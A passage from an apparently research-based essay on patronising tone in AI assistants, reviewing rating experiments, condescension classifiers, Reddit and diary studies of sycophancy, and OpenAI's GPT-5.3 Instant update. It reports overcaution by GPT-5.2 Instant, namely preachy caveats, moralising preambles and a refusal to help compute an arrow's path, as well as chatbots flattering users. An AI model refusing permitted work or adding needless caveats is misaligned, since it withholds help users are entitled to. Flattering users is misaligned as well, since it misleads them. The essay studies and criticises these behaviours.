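
### Ratings, comments and classifiers

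Two recent experiments used related questions instead of asking people directly whether an answer was condescending. In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), participants rated the statement "The chatbot treated me with respect." In *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026), they rated whether a message had threatened their freedom to choose or tried to pressure them. Someone can find an assistant respectful overall and still feel patronised by one sentence, and a blunt order can feel pushy without feeling patronising.

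Both teams also asked open questions and sorted the replies by theme. These replies can reveal reactions that no rating item covers. However, a participant who felt patronised may not have mentioned it, and neither team reported how many participants did mention it.

In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 text in ten varieties of English and asked native speakers of those varieties to rate how condescending the answers were. Condescension was 15% worse in answers to the eight varieties not usually treated as standard than in answers to Standard American or British English. The raters knew how an answer would sound to someone who spoke as they did, which annotators from elsewhere might not. Both models are now old, but the result suggests that an average across all users can hide condescension towards some of them.

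Model judges can also label tone, but their results depend on how the labels are defined. A judge prompt in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) allows exactly one label per answer. The patronising label covers answers that assume low competence, such as "This is very easy, you just need to", while "I understand how frustrating that can be" is an example of the supportive label. A judge that followed this prompt would probably label stock sympathy supportive, even if the user found it patronising, and could not apply both labels.

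Researchers have also trained classifiers on collections of condescending text. *TalkDown* (Wang and Potts, 2019) started from Reddit replies that quoted part of a comment and used a word related to condescension. Crowdworkers then reviewed 4,992 examples and labelled 65.2% as condescending. The labels therefore started from a reader's objection, which is closer to perceived condescension than an annotator's opinion of an isolated sentence.

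Wang and Potts argue that such sentences are hard to judge in isolation. A remark that is friendly between friends can be condescending when a customer makes it to a shop assistant, and condescension can include insincere praise. They tested their classifier on data with 20 ordinary passages for every condescending one. Its F1 score, averaged over the two classes, was 0.650 with only the quoted passage as input and 0.684 with the preceding text included. Labelling every passage as ordinary would have scored 0.488.

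The other main collection, *Don't Patronize Me!* (Pérez-Almendros, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert, 2020), contains 10,637 paragraphs from news reports about groups such as refugees, disabled people and poor families, with 995 classed as patronising. Chance-corrected agreement between the two main annotators was only 0.41, rising to 0.61 without the borderline cases. In *Patronizing and Condescending Language Detection in English and Mandarin*, Xiang, Wang and Cortés Lemos (2026) report an F1 score of 0.528 for a newer detector and note that people also find this language hard to spot.

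Some of the categories in *Don't Patronize Me!* fit emotional preambles well. "Presupposition" means treating a situation as certain without enough information, as the assistant did when it assumed that the user with the dripping tap was frustrated. "Authority voice" includes explaining people's own situation to them. But the news paragraphs are about a group, whereas an assistant addresses the user directly. Neither collection contains assistant answers, so researchers would have to check a classifier against users' own judgements before trusting its scores for preambles.

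### Emotional support shown before the advice

In *Watching AI Think*, 234 people told a chatbot about personal problems. Each participant used one of three versions of the chatbot and discussed both a habit they wanted to improve and a recent situation that had caused difficult feelings.

Two of the chatbot's three versions showed a short "thinking" text for five seconds before giving advice, and the third showed none. In the emotional version, participants read that the chatbot intended to be empathetic. One person who felt overwhelmed by tasks read that it wanted "their feelings of being overwhelmed" to be "validated and met with empathy". In the expert version, participants read that the chatbot would give reliable, evidence-based guidance. GPT-4o wrote the advice under the same instructions in all three versions, so the experiment comes close to testing the effect of a preamble.

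| Average rating | Emotional text | Expert text | No text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emotional responsiveness (0–100) | 49.1 | 39.2 | 35.2 |
| Understanding and trust (0–100) | 65.4 | 71.6 | 61.7 |
| Overall perceived empathy (0–100) | 55.6 | 52.2 | 45.8 |
| Warmth (1–7) | 4.71 | 4.22 | 4.01 |
| Competence (1–7) | 5.29 | 5.58 | 5.19 |
| Respect (1–7) | 5.51 | 5.49 | 5.26 |
| Wish to use the chatbot again (1–7) | 4.36 | 4.24 | 3.79 |

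Compared with no text, the emotional text significantly raised emotional responsiveness, empathy and warmth. Only the expert text significantly raised understanding and trust. The differences in competence, respect and willingness to use the chatbot again were not significant.

The comments were more divided than the ratings. Many people who saw the emotional text felt supported, and several compared the chatbot to a friend. Others, who thought of chatbots as tools, called its emotional support "patronizing", "weird" or "inauthentic". One participant said a habit did not call for deep emotional support. Another was disappointed because the text had led them to expect more empathy and personal detail in the advice.

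A minority like this may barely change a group's average. If eight of the 77 people in the emotional group had felt patronised and each lowered their respect rating by two points, the average would have fallen by only 0.2, which is too little for an experiment of this size to detect reliably. Some people may therefore have minded the text even though the experiment found no significant difference in respect.

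Leaving out the text had disadvantages too. Some people in the group without it felt the chatbot hadn't tried to acknowledge their situation, and several found it boring. In the expert group, one person thought the advice was more credible without flattery, while others felt dismissed.

The text is only partly comparable to a real preamble because it appeared in a separate panel, referred to "the user" in the third person and described what the chatbot intended to do. It also came with a five-second pause, which many participants took as a sign of effort. The group that saw no text had no pause, so the wait may explain some of the difference between the groups.

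### Polite advice can sound condescending too

*Polite But Boring?* examined psychological reactance, the resistance people feel when something threatens their freedom to choose. Its 158 participants imagined they were about to ignore sensible advice, for example by eating fast food despite high blood pressure. They told their plan to a chatbot, which tried to change their minds in one of three styles.

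The direct chatbot told the person what they should and should not do. The polite one made suggestions, such as "have you considered trying a lighter meal". The last one expressed disapproval as if by accident and then corrected itself, with plenty of "um" and "I mean". Each participant saw a single style in two scenarios, one about their own life and one about a social issue such as saving water.

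| | Direct | Polite | Slips and corrections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anger (1–7) | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom (1–7) | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Surprise (1–7) | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Persuasiveness (1–7) | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Comments that described a change of plan | 11% | 33% | 22% |

The polite style caused the least anger and was the most persuasive, but many participants found it bland or generic. Some participants called the direct chatbot condescending, and one felt that it "thought I was idiot". Several also called the polite chatbot condescending. One compared it to a parent, and another found the tone childish, "like I hadn't thought of that before".

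That last remark suggests that condescension may come from what a message assumes about the reader as well as from its tone. In the scenarios, the person had already decided to follow the healthy advice. Softer wording made a reminder less annoying on average, but any reminder still told them something they knew.

These results don't mean that an assistant needs a polite preamble. The direct style consisted of commands such as "You should not buy a new larger television", which are much harsher than a plain answer. The polite messages often included a reason, such as better health or lower emissions, which could have made them more persuasive. Cox and colleagues also asked people to imagine their intentions, so the comments about changing plans do not describe real behaviour.

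### Complaints and praise from regular users

The participants in these experiments read only one or two answers. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on people with more experience, using discussions on Reddit's ChatGPT forum from July to December 2025. The researchers searched for 73 words related to sycophancy and collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments from 54,014 users. They then read part of this material closely and sorted it into themes.

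Praise in the opening lines was a common irritation. One user complained that ChatGPT always began by admiring the question, and wanted to scream, "Just answer the damn question directly." Many such users found the flattery inefficient rather than harmful. (The researchers paraphrased all the quotations to protect people's identities, so the wording is not exactly what users wrote.)

Users dealt with this in several ways. Some asked neutral questions that did not reveal which answer they hoped for, or told ChatGPT to challenge their reasoning. One thought telling it how to begin an answer worked better than telling it what to avoid. Others switched to a rival assistant or stopped discussing personal matters with AI. One learned to skip the compliments: "My eyes automatically jump to where the actual content starts."

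Other users defended the validation. Some had experienced trauma, isolation or a mental health crisis, and said it had helped them recognise abuse or be less critical of themselves. A self-described mental health practitioner praised GPT-4o for acknowledging how much courage it takes to seek help. Another user compared its replies to "unconditional positive regard", the psychotherapist Carl Rogers's term for accepting a client without judgement.

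Noshin and colleagues estimate that 9.5% of the discussions expressed negative feelings about sycophancy and 10.0% expressed positive ones. These figures come from word lists, which can misread complaints. For example, a post that quotes "Beautiful" and "Perfect" to mock ChatGPT's openings might be counted as positive. The search terms also selected people already discussing flattery or agreement, so the figures don't show how most ChatGPT users feel.

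*Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) studied nearly the opposite group, 24 people who used AI for emotional support at least once a week. They kept diaries for two weeks, writing 92 entries in total, and then gave interviews. Of the 24 participants, 22 also shared a total of 75 chat transcripts.

In the transcripts, assistants reflected feelings back to 14 participants, often starting with "It sounds like you're going through" or "That must've felt". They called feelings normal or understandable in chats with 15 participants and offered compliments or encouragement to 16. They agreed emphatically with six, with phrases such as "You've hit the nail on the head". The assistants' messages averaged 266 words, while participants' messages averaged 38, and some participants found the replies too long.

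Twenty-two of these 24 users described feeling better during or after a conversation, and several said they felt heard or validated. But half of the 24 also worried about sycophancy, including the risk of depending on something that only told them what they wanted to hear. People can therefore enjoy validation while distrusting it, and a single satisfaction score would not show this.

Seventeen participants came to trust the assistant partly by learning to shape its replies. One liked it because "I have trained it to respond how I want it to respond". This may explain some of the difference from the Reddit complaints, since wording a user has requested is less likely to feel imposed.

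The transcripts also differ from the single replies that Gueorguieva and colleagues studied, in which models rarely asked questions. In 42 of the 75 conversations, the assistant asked a personal question within its first three messages. Some participants had set up their assistant to respond like a therapist, so this rate may not be typical. Still, a template found in single replies may not describe longer conversations.

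The diary study could not show how many people try an assistant for emotional support and give up because they find it patronising. Volpato and colleagues recruited only frequent users, who had found AI support worth returning to, and excluded people taking mental health medication. Eight of the 32 participants who started did not finish. The Reddit sample, by contrast, probably contains too many people with strong opinions about flattery.

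### From GPT-5.2 Instant to GPT-5.3 Instant

In March 2026, OpenAI publicly acknowledged some of these complaints in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), its announcement of an update to ChatGPT's most-used model. OpenAI said that users had found GPT-5.2 Instant too cautious or "preachy", especially on sensitive subjects. It admitted that the model's tone could feel "cringe" and overbearing, and that the model sometimes made "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions".

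OpenAI said the new model would use fewer defensive or moralising preambles, unnecessary caveats and phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath." In its example, a user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco, and GPT-5.2 Instant begins, "First of all — you're not broken, and it's not just you." OpenAI called this opening unnecessary and unhelpful.

The user had not said they felt broken. By saying they weren't, the assistant implied that they might have thought so, or that someone reasonably could, which can be insulting even when the sentence sounds kind. This is similar to the presupposition category in *Don't Patronize Me!*.

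OpenAI says that GPT-5.3 Instant "jumps straight into the answer", but the model's sample reply doesn't quite do that. It begins by saying that many people, including attractive and capable ones, struggle with dating in the city, and that this usually isn't because something is wrong with them. It later adds that the user might not be the problem and that the difficulty is not a personal failure. An annotator looking for validation would probably find it in both replies.

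The new opening is still less presumptuous because it discusses people in general and gives some information about the city before turning to the user. A count of validating answers would not show this improvement. However, the reply says that the user is about to move to New York, which the question does not mention. Unless the assistant knew this from earlier conversations, it replaced an assumption about the user's feelings with one about their life.

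In another example, a user wants help calculating the path of an arrow over a very long distance. GPT-5.2 Instant opened by saying that it could help with the physics but not with hitting a real target, then listed safer alternatives. GPT-5.3 Instant agreed to help and asked about the bow, the distance and the wind. The improvement goes beyond style, because the new model helped with something the old one had refused to do. If a caveat reflects a real limit on what the assistant will do, removing the caveat but keeping the limit would leave the user less well informed.

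The announcement gives figures for accuracy but none for tone. OpenAI reports 26.8% fewer hallucinations (invented or false statements) with web search and 19.7% fewer without it on questions about areas such as medicine and law. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, the reductions were 22.5% with web search and 9.6% without it. The announcement does not include data on how often either model opened with reassurance, how many users had complained, or whether they preferred the new tone.

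OpenAI describes tone and conversational flow as "nuanced problems that don't always show up in benchmarks". That fits the evidence from public votes, in which a positive tone had a small advantage, and from ratings of single replies, which often favour warm wording. But researchers can measure tone. Findeis and colleagues, for example, found fewer compliments on users' questions from GPT-5.3-Chat than from GPT-5-Chat. OpenAI could have published similar counts of reassurance and moralising caveats, along with users' ratings of each.

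The company also acknowledged that ChatGPT could still sound stilted in languages such as Japanese and Korean. Users could adjust warmth and enthusiasm in the settings, which makes sense because preferences vary widely. But this leaves users to do some of the adjusting, and the same person may want warmth after a bereavement and none while fixing a spreadsheet.

Other developer guidance takes a similar approach. Noshin and colleagues report that OpenAI recommends custom instructions and ready-made personalities to reduce sycophancy. Anthropic advises users to phrase questions neutrally, ask for accuracy, check other sources, rephrase questions, start new conversations and talk to someone they trust. These steps mainly address misplaced agreement. A neutral question gives an assistant less to agree with, but the assistant may still open by praising the question.

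### Complaints and repeated exposure

The number of complaints about an assistant depends on how many people use it, how many of them are annoyed and how likely an annoyed person is to complain. Suppose 1,000 out of a million users post complaints about an opening. If one in 100 annoyed users posts a complaint, 100,000 people are annoyed, or 10% of users. If one in ten does, 10,000 are annoyed, or 1%. The number of complaints is the same in both cases, and satisfied users have little reason to post about a sentence they barely noticed.

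A rise in complaints after an update is hard to interpret. The update may have made the wording worse, or a popular post may have drawn attention to a phrase the assistant already used. Some people also object to any change in a familiar assistant. To estimate how many users the wording irritates, a developer would need to survey a random sample of current and former users.

But complaints reflect repeated exposure. If an assistant opens 30% of its answers with reassurance, someone who asks 20 questions a day will read about 42 such openings a week. Participants in *Watching AI Think* saw at most two supportive texts. Reddit users who object that every answer starts with praise are describing a pattern that nobody could detect in one reply.

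*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* offers some evidence from repeated use, covering six weeks of coaching conversations with three chatbots that differed in empathy. Only 13 people provided enough data for the main analysis, and they often could not tell the versions apart. But some participants noticed that the sessions became repetitive. Every version asked the same three questions each time, and one person asked the chatbot whether it got tired of repeating itself. Participants also became less inclined to follow the chatbots' suggestions as the weeks passed, although their step counts rose.

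Repetition did not clearly make people want less empathy. Of the 18 people who did not finish the study, nine had last used the version without empathy and three had last used the most empathetic one. These numbers are too small to show that empathy kept people in the study, but they are consistent with the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which people did not seem to tire of affirmation. People may tire of fixed wording or routines while still wanting the assistant to respond to how they feel.

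Repetitive preambles may do more harm by teaching users to skip the opening than by annoying them. A user who has learned that the first two sentences never matter will probably skip them even when they contain a warning about a drug interaction. Complaints suggest that some people have developed this habit, but measuring the harm would require an experiment that puts important information in the opening after participants have read many empty openings.
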